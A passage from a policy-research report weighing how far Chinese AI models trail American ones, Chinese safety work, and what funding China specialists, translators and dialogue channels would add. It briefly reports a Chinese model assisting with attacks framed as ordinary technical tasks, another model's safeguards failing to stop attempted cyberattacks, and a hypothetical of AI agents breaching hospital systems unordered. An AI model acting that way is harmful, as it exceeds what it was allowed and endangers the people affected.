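Part of the disagreement comes from using different tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for. GLM-5.2 likewise scored 75% on a public test of software engineering, against 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 42% on CAISI's unpublished test, against 78%. The private test may be harder, but the result is a good reason not to rely on public scores alone.

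The date of a comparison matters too. When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that it was three points behind the leader on another index. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). Someone who stopped reading in October would think China had almost caught up.

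These figures describe only released models. Laboratories in both countries may have better unreleased ones, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

### The safety work that outsiders missed

Outsiders may also have underestimated Chinese work on safety. In May 2024 the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, an American nonprofit, interviewed Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of Concordia AI for a podcast episode, *The State of AI Safety in China*. The council wrote in its summary that AI safety and governance are "much more advanced in China than is generally appreciated". Ng was responding to arguments that China did not care about AI risks and would probably do nothing to reduce them.

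The claim has held up well for research and official policy. Concordia's monthly count of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced systems has almost quadrupled since then, and the government's AI safety framework now describes loss of control in some detail. Graylin and colleagues report that after Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai in July 2026, a leading safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, now thinks foreigners may have asked the wrong question when they looked for a single Chinese AI safety institute, because China has spread the work among many organisations.

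It has held up less well for companies. Alvin Graylin heard in Shanghai that they mostly treat safety as compliance. Some developers told him that American chip restrictions left them less computing power for safety tests, though they had a commercial reason to say so. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to develop a working attack when the request looked like an ordinary technical task. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

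China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot has since deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to The Next Web in October 2026, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model is still far more dangerous, but Moonshot gave up some ability for the sake of safety.

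Language probably mattered more here than it did for R1. DeepSeek wrote its papers in English for other engineers, whereas many Chinese scientists warned about AI in Chinese, to Chinese audiences. Concordia had been summarising this work in English since 2023, but few people subscribed to its newsletter. Nobody measured what Western officials believed about Chinese safety work in 2024, so it is hard to say how many were wrong. Share prices did not fall when they found out, and this kind of surprise rarely comes up in arguments about whether the West was watching.

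### Weighing the explanations

The evidence best supports the view that R1 came as a surprise both because investors had not read papers written in English and because hardly anyone had expected China to match o1 so soon. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek* that China's own AI community rarely mentioned the company before December 2024. People in the same industry who spoke the same language had largely overlooked it, so a few more people in Washington who read Chinese might well have done the same.

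Good research is also an unreliable sign that a product is coming. Huang described a Chinese start-up whose founders published a method very similar to the one behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator, before Sora appeared. They worked on images first because images needed less computing power, and they lacked OpenAI's data and equipment. An analyst who predicted a breakthrough from every promising Chinese paper would have raised many false alarms.

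The idea that decision-makers ignored specialists fits Huawei better, since several public reports had pointed towards the chip. But American officials may have read those reports and doubted that SMIC could produce enough chips. Similarly, Institutional Investor suggests that R1 surprised Americans because they assumed their lead was insurmountable. If so, more reports would have helped only if they came from someone sceptical readers already trusted.

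The size of the market reaction needs a separate explanation. Investors had to judge how cheaper AI would affect demand for chips, and knowing more about China would not have settled that. With that knowledge, they could have learned about DeepSeek earlier and corrected the cost figure.

### Counting the times when nothing happened

R1, the Huawei chip and K3 are all famous because they surprised people, so they cannot show how often Western expectations about China are right. Disappointments get less attention. In 2023 Baidu claimed its chatbot matched GPT-4 on some tests, but according to Huang the claim proved wrong once people used it. In autumn 2026 the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, described more than two quiet months after K3 in which people in China asked whether the country's models were past their peak. Anyone in the West who had expected slow progress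 that autumn was right for a while, but got no headlines for it.

A good forecaster can still be surprised. Suppose an analyst says in each of ten quarters that there is a 10% chance of a Chinese model entering the world's top three, and it happens in one of them. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. This analyst would score 0.09, despite being surprised once. A colleague who said 90% every quarter would have expected the event when it came, but would score 0.73.

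A few people do publish forecasts that others can check. In October 2024 the annual State of AI report predicted that an open-source alternative would surpass OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests, and R1 nearly fulfilled this three months later. Dborin, in *Prediction*, extended a trend and concluded that open-weight models would catch up with closed ones on 3 December 2026. On that day Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

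Vague wording makes other forecasts hard to grade. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* includes a prediction that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the United States on a major leaderboard. K3 came first in at least the website design category on Arena, a site that ranks models. Whether that counts depends on whether the prediction was about one category or the overall ranking.

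A fair record would therefore need forecasts with dates, probabilities and a named test, collected before each release and kept whether or not anything happened. It would also need a simple baseline, such as the assumption that Chinese models will stay seven months behind. The most useful version would put the same questions to analysts who read Chinese and to AI researchers who do not. If the analysts did no better at predicting new models but much better at predicting new regulations, organisations would know which questions to ask their China specialists.

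## Whether language, access or trust is the scarcest input

People who want the AI risk field to deal better with China disagree about what is holding it back. Some think too few people can understand Chinese sources. Others think enough people can, but few can get a meeting with anyone influential. A third group thinks meetings happen, but neither side believes what it hears or has the power to act on it. Funders need to know which view is right, because a new translator will not help an organisation that cannot get a reply from Beijing.

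### Who holds each view

Hardly anyone argues that language alone is the problem. 80,000 Hours came closest in its 2018 guide, which called knowledge "the key bottleneck" but meant knowledge of Chinese culture, history and current affairs as well as the language. The 2023 post *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* gives an example of what can go wrong without such knowledge. Some Western readers had taken a new Chinese guideline on AI as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty to limit the technology. The writer, who lived in China, called the guideline a public relations statement that nobody there was discussing. One commenter objected that the post offered almost no evidence. If those readers were wrong, they misjudged how much weight the text carried, and a better translation would not have corrected that.

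The post's main complaint is that too few people can work in both the Western and the Chinese communities, which is closer to the view that access is scarce. But meetings with Chinese scientists and scholars are no longer rare. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites Concordia AI's count of 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West. Meetings with powerful officials are much rarer, and contacts alone may not secure them. During the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his counterpart on an emergency telephone line, but the Chinese military would not connect the call.

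The best support for the view that trust is scarce comes from a Geopolitechs writer who took part in unofficial talks and names trust as the biggest obstacle from the Chinese side. Many Chinese analysts doubt that Washington wants safety for its own sake while it tightens chip controls, and many expect a later Congress or president to undo any agreement. The same writer was impressed by how deeply some American experts understood Chinese AI policy. This is some evidence against a shortage of Chinese-language readers, though organizers naturally invite the best-informed people.

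The Asia Society puts more weight on the inability to act, citing what it calls an "expertise-authority gap". When presidents endorse talks without closing that gap, the result is "a channel, not a process".

Kimmel, a former American diplomat, also polled seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China and six people from unofficial dialogues and AI safety. They rated twelve possible topics for official talks by how much each mattered and how likely talks were to make progress. Both groups thought the topics valuable, but the former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two of them: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

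The poll suggests that people who have negotiated with China think the main difficulty is getting results rather than finding something worth discussing. Kimmel polled a small group of contacts and people they recommended, with no separate group of Chinese officials. Former officials may also be too pessimistic because they remember talks that failed, while people who volunteer for unofficial dialogues probably started out more optimistic.

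The failed official talks in Geneva in 2024 could support any of the three views. The right governments met but achieved little, perhaps because their delegations did not match or, as the Asia Society thinks, because both lacked technical expertise. But Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Chinese delegates wanted an end to export controls. China had publicly complained about chip controls since 2022, so someone who followed Chinese statements closely could have warned the Americans to expect this.

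### Whether the two sides need to trust each other

Several people with long experience of China think that trust is the wrong thing to aim for. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls it "both unrealistic and unnecessary". He wants each side to become confident that the other understands the technology and its dangers, whatever the other's intentions. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, Americans can ask how China tests for it instead of taking their word for it, and the answers will often show whether anyone has thought hard about the problem.

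David Edelman says the Brookings dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust. A China-US Focus article likewise argues that limited technical cooperation does not require "strategic mutual trust". A Jewish World Review column considers trust unrealistic and proposes "mutual visibility" instead, but it borrows Sheehan's wording, so it adds little independent support.

These writers disagree less than they seem to, because they have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Two laboratories can compare methods for testing whether a model helps to make pathogens if each thinks the other competent. But before promising to stop training powerful models, each government would want either to trust the other or to check what it was doing. Chinese experts told the Geopolitechs writer that joint evaluations could become a cover for spying on Chinese companies.

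Distrust can also distort a correctly translated message. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot properly assess a model's safety without access to it. The Asia Society notes that in Washington this argument can easily sound like an attempt to get American technology.

### A model in which every step must succeed

A simple model shows why the scarcest ability matters so much. Suppose someone wants a Chinese agency to adopt a safety test. That person must read the agency's documents correctly, find the right official, be believed, and be talking to someone who is able to act. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have gone well, the chance of success is all four multiplied together:

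chance of success = reading × finding × belief × ability to act

Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the values here are invented. If they are 0.8 for reading, 0.6 for finding the right person, 0.2 for being believed and 0.3 for the listener being able to act, the chance of success is 0.029, or about 3%. The table shows how that chance changes if one probability rises by 0.1 and the others stay the same.

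| Step improved | Change | Chance of success | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.029 | – |
| Reading correctly | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.032 | 12.5% |
| Finding the right person | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.034 | 17% |
| Being believed | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.043 | 50% |
| Listener able to act | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.038 | 33% |

Adding 0.1 to the probability of one step raises the chance of success by 0.1 times the product of the other three, so the gain is largest for the least likely step. The other three multiply to 0.144 for belief and 0.036 for reading, so the same improvement raises the chance of success four times as much for belief. Even perfect reading would raise the chance of success only to 0.036.

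However, a funder should consider how much each step costs to improve as well as which step is weakest. If raising belief by 0.1 costs more than four times as much as raising reading by 0.1, the money does more good spent on reading. This is quite possible, since one salary pays for another reader, while a Chinese official's opinion of Americans depends heavily on things no nonprofit controls.

The model becomes misleading when improving one ability also improves another. 80,000 Hours notes that speaking Chinese makes it easier to make friends in China and shows an interest in the country. Suppose a fluent new colleague raises reading from 0.8 to 0.9, and also finding the right person from 0.6 to 0.65 and belief from 0.2 to 0.25. The chance of success becomes 0.044, slightly better than raising belief alone to 0.3, so someone who looked only at the table would badly undervalue this colleague.

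Trust can improve understanding too. David Lampton, who chaired the US-China Education Trust's working group, expects access to China for advanced study and archival research to remain difficult as long as mutual trust is low. Brookings and Tsinghua's glossary of AI terms, which grew out of a lasting relationship, is more encouraging. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that the two teams updated it in January 2026 and argues that it helps two different regulatory systems communicate accurately.

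Politics can also change several of the probabilities at once. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change. Suppose that in good years the probability of belief is 0.4 and that of being able to act is 0.5, while in equally common bad years they are 0 and 0.1. Their averages are still 0.2 and 0.3, but the average chance of success is now 0.048, all of it from the good years. This fits Ryan Hass's experience of the Brookings dialogue, where some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and then progress came in sudden steps. An organisation may therefore need to keep its readers and contacts through bad years to have them ready when relations improve.

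### Different work needs different people

Monitoring requires people who can read Chinese documents and judge their importance, and someone at home who will use the results. It does not require anyone in China to trust the analyst or even meet them. For an organisation that only wants to know what Chinese regulators are doing, the ability to read Chinese may well be the scarcest input.

Negotiation depends much more on trusted contacts and officials with authority than on language expertise, since professional interpreters can do much of the language work. Choosing the right topic can also reduce how much trust is needed, because each government has its own reasons to cooperate on shared dangers. When Kimmel combined the ratings for importance and feasibility, the leading topics included several such dangers: nuclear risk, AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, and threats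 from terrorists and other non-state actors.

Some access may also be closed to Western specialists, however good their Chinese is. 80,000 Hours says that Chinese citizenship matters most in jobs that involve working closely with the Chinese government, including research posts at state-backed universities and think tanks. It usually matters little in work on coordination between China and the West.

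Designing a treaty requires someone who knows both how Chinese institutions work and how to verify that a country is keeping its promises, which is a rarer combination. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, shows the difficulty. It proposes a 20-year ban on the most powerful AI models. Regulators in each country would enforce the ban with "adequate independence from political decision-making", and could shut down a company's training runs or withdraw its licence. China has no regulators independent in this sense, since the Communist Party directs the ministries and agencies.

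Local governments could also undermine such a treaty. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong provinces under-reported emissions and disabled air monitors to protect local industry, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Officials proud of a local AI company might well protect it in the same way. An expert on verification would realise that a company could train several models below the treaty's limit on computing power and then merge them, but might not expect the city government to help the company hide this.

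Nuclear inspections offer a possible way around the lack of independent regulators. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Chinese civil nuclear sites alongside Chinese bodies within Party-led ministries. An AI treaty could similarly require competent regulators and outside inspection instead of political independence. However, according to Geopolitechs, China would probably refuse to let foreigners examine a model's weights, code and training data, and promises are hard to verify when outsiders can check them only by using the finished model. China specialists can identify which inspections Beijing would refuse, but finding alternatives that still show whether a promise is being kept requires technical expertise.

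A critic of ControlAI's plan argued in 2025 that research on China's domestic AI rules rarely connects with treaty design. This was one person's impression of the literature, and the critic mentioned exceptions, including work by GovAI. Still, employers' descriptions of the jobs they want to fill suggest a similar division.

### What employers ask for

In spring 2026, IAPS advertised for a manager and one or two researchers for its four-person international team (*International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager*). It divided the research into "strategic thinking", which includes what forms of cooperation between rival countries would be desirable, and "China-watching". Applicants needed to be good at only one. Safe AI Forum sought an events associate by January 2026, and its *Fellow* describes a research post. Concordia AI advertised a job in international governance, and MATS's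 *Safe AI Forum* describes research fellowships with the forum.

| Role | Knowledge of China required | Other skills sought |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS, China-watching | Strong Mandarin | AI policy, research |
| IAPS, strategic thinking | None | New ideas for policy |
| IAPS, manager | "Not essential" | Experience of managing people |
| Concordia AI, governance | Professional Mandarin reading and listening | Policy writing in English |
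| Safe AI Forum, events | None | Organising events |
| Safe AI Forum, fellow | Familiarity with China or experience there; no language level | AI safety research |
| MATS, fellow with the forum | Native or bilingual Chinese; knowledge of Chinese laboratories | Technical skill; turning principles into tests; existing contacts |

The MATS fellowship comes closest to the combination of skills that treaty design needs. Its possible projects include shared testing methods, AI incident reporting and ways to verify international commitments. The fellowship's page does not clearly separate essential skills from desirable ones, so a successful applicant need not have all of them. Its mentor, Yawen Duan, seems to have most of them. He led the work on Concordia AI's risk framework with the Shanghai laboratory before joining the Safe AI Forum. His move filled a gap at the forum but took an experienced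 person away from Concordia, so it did not reduce the shortage in the field.

IAPS set a fairly modest standard for reading Chinese. It suggested level 4 or above in the HSK, China's standard test for foreign learners, and expected that even strong candidates might have a limited understanding of policy documents without dictionaries or machine translation. IAPS may have been unable to find better readers, or it may think that software makes them less necessary. It also offered China-watchers the same salary ranges as other researchers. A severe shortage of readers would normally raise their pay, but IAPS sets salaries by a formula based on seniority, experience and location, so the equal pay is only weak evidence against a shortage.

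None of these organisations reported how many people applied or which skills the unsuccessful candidates lacked. IAPS said its posts would stay open until filled, but employers routinely say this. The advertisements therefore list the skills employers want without showing which ones they fail to find.

The shortage may partly be a shortage of jobs. 80,000 Hours warns that full-time translation work on AI safety could be hard to find, and is unsure how many China specialists research groups such as GovAI can employ. It suggests volunteering or short contracts instead. It also thinks leading American and British AI companies rarely advertise policy jobs focused on China. A graduate with excellent Chinese might therefore not find work in the field, even while organisations in it complain that they lack expertise.

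The clearest report of hard-to-fill posts comes from outside the AI risk field. The US government has trouble hiring people who have lived in China. The US-China Education Trust blamed candidates' worries about security clearances, so some people with this experience exist but are not applying.

### Evidence that would separate the three views

The value of reading Chinese would be the easiest to test. An organisation could give ten Chinese documents to analysts who read Chinese, give machine translations of the same documents to analysts who don't, and ask both groups what their employer should do. Specialists could then mark the answers without knowing which group had written each one. If the two groups gave equally good advice, reading Chinese would not be the scarce ability, at least for documents that someone has already found.

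To find out what limits access, organisations could record every request for a meeting with a Chinese official or adviser, who made the introduction, and whether anyone replied. If most requests from well-connected people succeeded and most from strangers failed, introductions would be worth funding. If officials refused everyone during a political dispute, more introductions would not help much.

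Separating a lack of trust from an inability to act is harder, because officials seldom explain why they ignore a proposal. Convenors could follow each proposal for a year after a meeting and ask participants, in confidence, where it stopped. An official might not have passed it on because he or she doubted the visitors' motives, or might have believed them but found that no agency had the power to carry it out. Kimmel's poll would also be more useful with a larger sample that included Chinese officials, and with a question about which of these obstacles had stopped earlier talks.

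For each China post, employers could publish the number of qualified applicants, the time it took to fill the post and the skill that the best rejected candidates most often lacked, all at almost no cost. If many applicants read Chinese well but few understood how to test or verify AI systems, the field should teach technical skills to China specialists before it pays for more language courses.

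## What one more specialist or channel would add

A new specialist or channel can reduce catastrophic risk only by changing a decision made by someone with power. An analyst could write accurate reports about Chinese AI for ten years without changing any such decision. Whose decision matters depends on whether the work aims to correct false beliefs, share testing methods, prepare for incidents or support agreements.

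### Which decisions would have to change

Correcting a false belief helps when someone is about to act on it. Managers at an American lab might cut safety tests short because they think a Chinese rival is only weeks behind and will not test its model. If an analyst could show them that the rival was further behind, they might delay the release by a month to continue testing.

Accurate information does not always support caution, however. Correcting Sihao Huang's 2024 estimate of the American lead, for example, would have weakened an argument for going slowly. Accurate beliefs are probably still better on balance, because a policy that depends on an imaginary lead can collapse as soon as a model like R1 appears.

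Sharing testing methods could change what a developer or regulator checks before release, and what happens when a model fails. In China, engineers in the standards group WG9 might put a test for loss of control into a national standard. Sheehan leans towards making the sharing of testing methods the subject of the official talks, with a focus on threats that cross borders. This sharing requires no treaty, since each country can adopt a better test for its own reasons.

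AI companies find it difficult to do more than share methods, even with other companies in their own country. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises donors on grants, advertises a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting security inspections between leading AI companies. If two companies in San Francisco find such cooperation hard, American and Chinese companies are unlikely to open their models to each other soon.

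Preparing for incidents can help whoever receives an alert decide how to respond. Suppose AI agents from a Chinese company break into the computers of American hospitals without anyone having ordered it. Officials in Washington would have to decide within hours whether to treat this as an attack by China. A prompt message from Beijing, in terms that both governments had already agreed on, might persuade them to wait for evidence. Specialists can help write those terms and rehearse such a case, but nobody will know whether the preparation works until a real incident happens.

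Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the new dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the chance of accidental escalation. The United States and the Soviet Union used such measures during the Cold War. She notes that the new arrangements include no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development.

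An agreement that did restrain it would require the American president and the Chinese leadership to accept a limit that made them give something up. Specialists can look for places where the two sides already overlap, as *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) does by comparing more than 40 policy and company documents. Such overlap is a reasonable place to start a conversation, though the trouble over *anquan* shows that two governments can use the same word and mean different things.

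### Reasons to expect a large effect

The simplest argument for adding one more specialist is that so few people do this work. If between 25 and 100 people in the AI risk field work on China, one more increases the total by 1% to 4%. Few professions that deal with a problem this large are that small.

Newcomers can also become useful quickly. Schneider describes Saif Khan, a former lawyer with a physics degree, who advanced beyond the existing knowledge of American semiconductor policy after only two years at CSET. Schneider attributes this more to the freedom CSET gave its staff than to unusual talent. According to Schneider, CSET's research transformed the debate on chip export controls, which shows that a few analysts can affect decisions. But such influence does not necessarily lower the risk, since Chinese officials resent the controls and the dispute over them has made talks on safety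 harder.

Schneider also gave rough odds for each step from a grant to a safer world. He put the chance that Western research funding can influence policy towards China at 80–90%, the chance that more money can improve the research at 75–90%, and the chance that dealing with China differently could materially reduce catastrophic risk at 40–60%. Multiplying these gives 24–49%. He called the numbers hunches, and he was mainly thinking of war. They are also odds that such work could succeed, so the chance that one extra analyst makes the difference must be far lower.

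Former American officials made a different argument in July 2026. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going", Chow reports. This argument can persuade Americans who distrust Beijing, because it makes talks worthwhile even if China concedes nothing. But Chu also asked how the United States could otherwise understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials can read that remark too, which gives them a good reason to send delegates who will say very little. And an American advantage would not necessarily lower the risk of catastrophe.

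### Reasons to expect a small one

Sheehan expects the most important steps to be domestic for now, which counts against sending more people into this work. He doubts that either country will act because the other has promised to do the same. He studies Chinese AI policy for a living, so he has no obvious interest in playing down its importance.

If Sheehan is right, someone who could work either on an American testing law or on a treaty with China should probably choose the law. His view is a much weaker argument against the work of a China specialist who advises the people drafting that law or discusses tests with engineers in Shanghai, because both activities help with domestic action. He also thinks engagement can be useful for warning the other side about new risks and for sharing safety practices.

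80,000 Hours expects the typical person on this path to have little impact because four conditions must all hold. The person must be in a position to influence an important decision at the right time and have the judgement to push it in a good direction. Advanced AI must turn out to have very large effects. Coordination between China and the West must be possible, but not so easy that it would happen anyway.

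If each of these four conditions had an even chance of holding, all four would hold one time in sixteen. At 30% each, it would be less than one time in a hundred. The last two conditions are the same for everybody, so if coordination is impossible, a hundred specialists will fail just as one would. Better training and more recruits improve only the chance that somebody competent is in the right place.

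80,000 Hours also tells readers to ask what would happen without them. A graduate adds almost nothing by taking a post that an equally good candidate would have filled. If the field has more people who read Chinese than jobs for them, paying for a new post adds more than training another applicant.

### How crowding reduces the value of a new channel

Suppose that each channel has a 10% chance of carrying a decisive message, such as a warning that stops a dangerous release, and that the channels succeed or fail independently. The first channel raises the chance that the message gets through from zero to 10%. The second helps only if the first has failed, which happens 90% of the time, so it adds 9 percentage points. In general, the channel numbered *n* adds

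0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

and the tenth adds 3.9 points. Ten channels together have a 65% chance of success.

The same political dispute can close every channel in the same week, so the channels are not independent. Many of them also rely on the same few professors at Tsinghua. Suppose that relations are so bad half the time that no channel works, and that each has a 20% chance of working the rest of the time. Each still has a 10% chance on average, but the tenth channel now adds only 1.3 percentage points to the chance that at least one works.

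Channels can also reinforce one another. A Chinese official might dismiss a warning from one American scientist but take it seriously after hearing it from a second, unconnected source. If an official needs to hear the warning from two sources, a single channel achieves nothing, and each additional channel adds more than the one before it, up to the tenth.

| Channel | Points added if independent | If politics blocks all channels half the time | If the official must hear it twice |
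|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Second | 9.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Fifth | 6.6 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Tenth | 3.9 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Thirteenth | 2.8 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Chance of success with ten | 65% | 45% | 26% |

The table includes a thirteenth channel because Concordia AI has counted 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West. A thirteenth that invited the professors who usually attend would probably add less than a point, because it would usually succeed or fail along with the other dialogues. It also could not provide a second, independent source.

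A channel to a different institution could add more. Few foreigners know the Cyberspace Administration of China well, so a working contact there would be closer to a first channel than a thirteenth. The value of a new dialogue is therefore hard to judge from the number of existing ones without knowing who would take part.

### Whether official talks make unofficial ones less useful

The new official dialogue and incident channel make unofficial talks less useful for passing simple messages. If Scott Bessent wants He Lifeng to know something, he can tell him directly, and sending it through a professor would only raise doubts about whether the message was genuine. David Edelman said in the Brookings podcast that unofficial talks can never claim better access than official ones and should aim to contribute better ideas.

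Unofficial talks are now more useful for working out details because officials may use the results. For example, officials need a careful definition of an "AI incident" now that the governments have agreed to an incident channel, but they had little use for one before. Ryan Hass said in the same podcast that both sides must agree on the agenda and on what they expect before the delegations meet. People who have discussed these subjects together for years can easily find out where those expectations differ.

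Unofficial groups can also maintain contact if the official dialogue stops, as it did after the single meeting in Geneva in 2024. But they can cause confusion while official talks continue, because a Chinese participant might mistake an American professor's suggestion for an offer from the US government, especially if the professor has recently left it. Convenors can reduce this risk by telling their own government what they plan to discuss and telling their guests that they do not speak for it.

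Official talks probably make existing dialogues with technical members more valuable and new general dialogues less valuable. Another meeting at which experts agree that AI is dangerous would add little now that both presidents have endorsed human control.

### When a channel does more harm than good

A channel is worth opening only if

chance of helping × benefit > chance of harm × damage

Suppose a decisive message is worth 100 units, and each channel has a 2% chance of causing an accident that does 200 units of damage, for an expected damage of 4 units. The first channel has an expected benefit of 10 units, so it is clearly worth opening. If the channels are independent, the expected benefit falls to 4.3 units for the ninth and 3.9 for the tenth, so only the first nine are worth opening. If politics often blocks all the channels at once, only the first five are.

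These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that every accident does new damage. But crowding reduces the benefit of each new channel without necessarily making it safer. A field that has just enough channels can therefore do harm by adding more of the same kind.

Adding a specialist or channel can also do harm beyond the legal and security problems described earlier. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers whether joint safety research might advance a rival's AI, reveal sensitive information or give a participant a chance to do damage. 80,000 Hours warns that someone who joins a Chinese AI company to work on safety might instead speed up its products. It adds that a specialist who helps bring about a compromise should ask what harmful uses of AI it might allow.

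Bad information can do harm too. If a visitor returns from Beijing and wrongly reports that the leadership is ready for a treaty, American campaigners may spend a year on the wrong proposal. Officials who discover the mistake may then be slower to believe the next visitor.

One careless group can harm everyone because outsiders seldom distinguish between small organisations with similar aims. Suppose a Western group publishes a Chinese scientist's private remark. The scientist's university might then refuse permission for meetings with any foreign AI safety group, including those that had kept remarks private for years. The careless group would get the publicity but suffer only part of the damage, so it has too little reason to be careful.

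The danger also grows with the number of groups, even if each is fairly sensible. Suppose ten groups separately consider the same unwise announcement, and each has a 5% chance of misjudging it and going ahead. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This is why 80,000 Hours advises people to consult others and avoid acting alone, even when they think doing so is justified.

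If every newcomer needed approval from the established convenors, the convenors could keep out rivals or block an approach they had not thought of. A newcomer could instead ask several experienced people for their objections, including at least one with nothing to lose from the competition, and then decide.

### What the money buys

Published grants give a rough idea of what each kind of work costs. For analysts, Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* records a 2025 grant for a research project led by Sheehan, and Open Philanthropy lists another two-year grant of $597,717 for his work. The Ford Foundation has paid for research at Stanford on advanced technology in China and, earlier, for DigiChina's translations. The Safe AI Forum has received money from Open Philanthropy and, for the scientists' dialogues, from the Packard Foundation (*SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum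 Institute*).

| What the grant paid for | Amount | Per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts: Sheehan's project at Carnegie, 2025 | $443,732 over two years | $222,000 | Good Ventures |
| Analysts: Stanford, 2024–26 | $485,000 over two years | $243,000 | Ford Foundation |
| Convenor: Safe AI Forum | $1,167,513 in two grants | Not stated | Good Ventures |
| Convenor: scientists' dialogues, 2025 and 2026 | $300,000, then $150,000 | The same | Packard Foundation |
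| Fellowships: European technology policy, with running costs | $461,069 | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
| Shared translation: DigiChina, 2020–22 | $350,000 over two years | $175,000 | Ford Foundation |

The grants with a stated period all come to between $150,000 and $300,000 a year. Each may cover only part of the cost of the work, and the fellowship grant, to Training for Good, was not for China specialists. Still, the amounts are close enough that a funder should choose mainly by what each option would add.

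These are ordinary sums for the field's donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says in its *Request for Proposals* that its AI governance grants typically range from $200,000 to $2 million a year. CSET was far more expensive, at $55 million over its first five years. According to Schneider, some of its reports cost more than $750,000 each, while most think tanks spend $100,000 to $200,000 per report.

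The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a group of donors, tries to estimate the value of additional money directly. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that each evaluator specifies how useful further funding would be to each applicant. Software then combines these judgements into suggested grants, which the donor can adjust. The recommended grant to the Oxford China Policy Lab was $719,000 in 2025, a third of it on condition that other donors contributed too, and about $1.6 million in 2026.

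The increase suggests that well-informed evaluators still saw good uses for money at the lab. But the round also grew, from $34 million to $64 million, so the lab's share rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%. The evaluators were judging the lab's potential, so the grants are not evidence of what it has achieved.

Shared translation carries the least risk of harm, and every organisation can use the result. At $175,000 a year, a service with 100 users would cost $1,750 per user. Since AI models can now do most plain translation, new money should go to checking and interpreting important passages. In 2022 Schneider suggested a central collection of Chinese government documents and translation software designed for them. General AI models have largely made such software unnecessary, but the collection would still be useful, especially if it kept copies of texts that foreigners might later lose access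 to.

Paying for an analyst makes most sense when a particular decision-maker is waiting for the answers, and less sense when the analyst would write general reports on Chinese AI for no specific reader. An analyst can keep working when relations with China are bad, and can inform the domestic decisions that Sheehan thinks matter most.

Of the four options, convenors are the most exposed to crowding and unexpected political events, but they are also the only one whose main job is to bring people face to face. A funder could get more by paying an existing meeting series to invite regulators and test engineers than by starting a new one, because the existing convenor already knows how to protect its guests.

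One year of Sheehan's project would pay for seven fellowships the size of a $30,000 Boren award, but most fellows will not become analysts, and those who want to may not find a job. Following each fellowship with two guaranteed years of work would waste less talent, although each place would then cost nearly as much as hiring an analyst.
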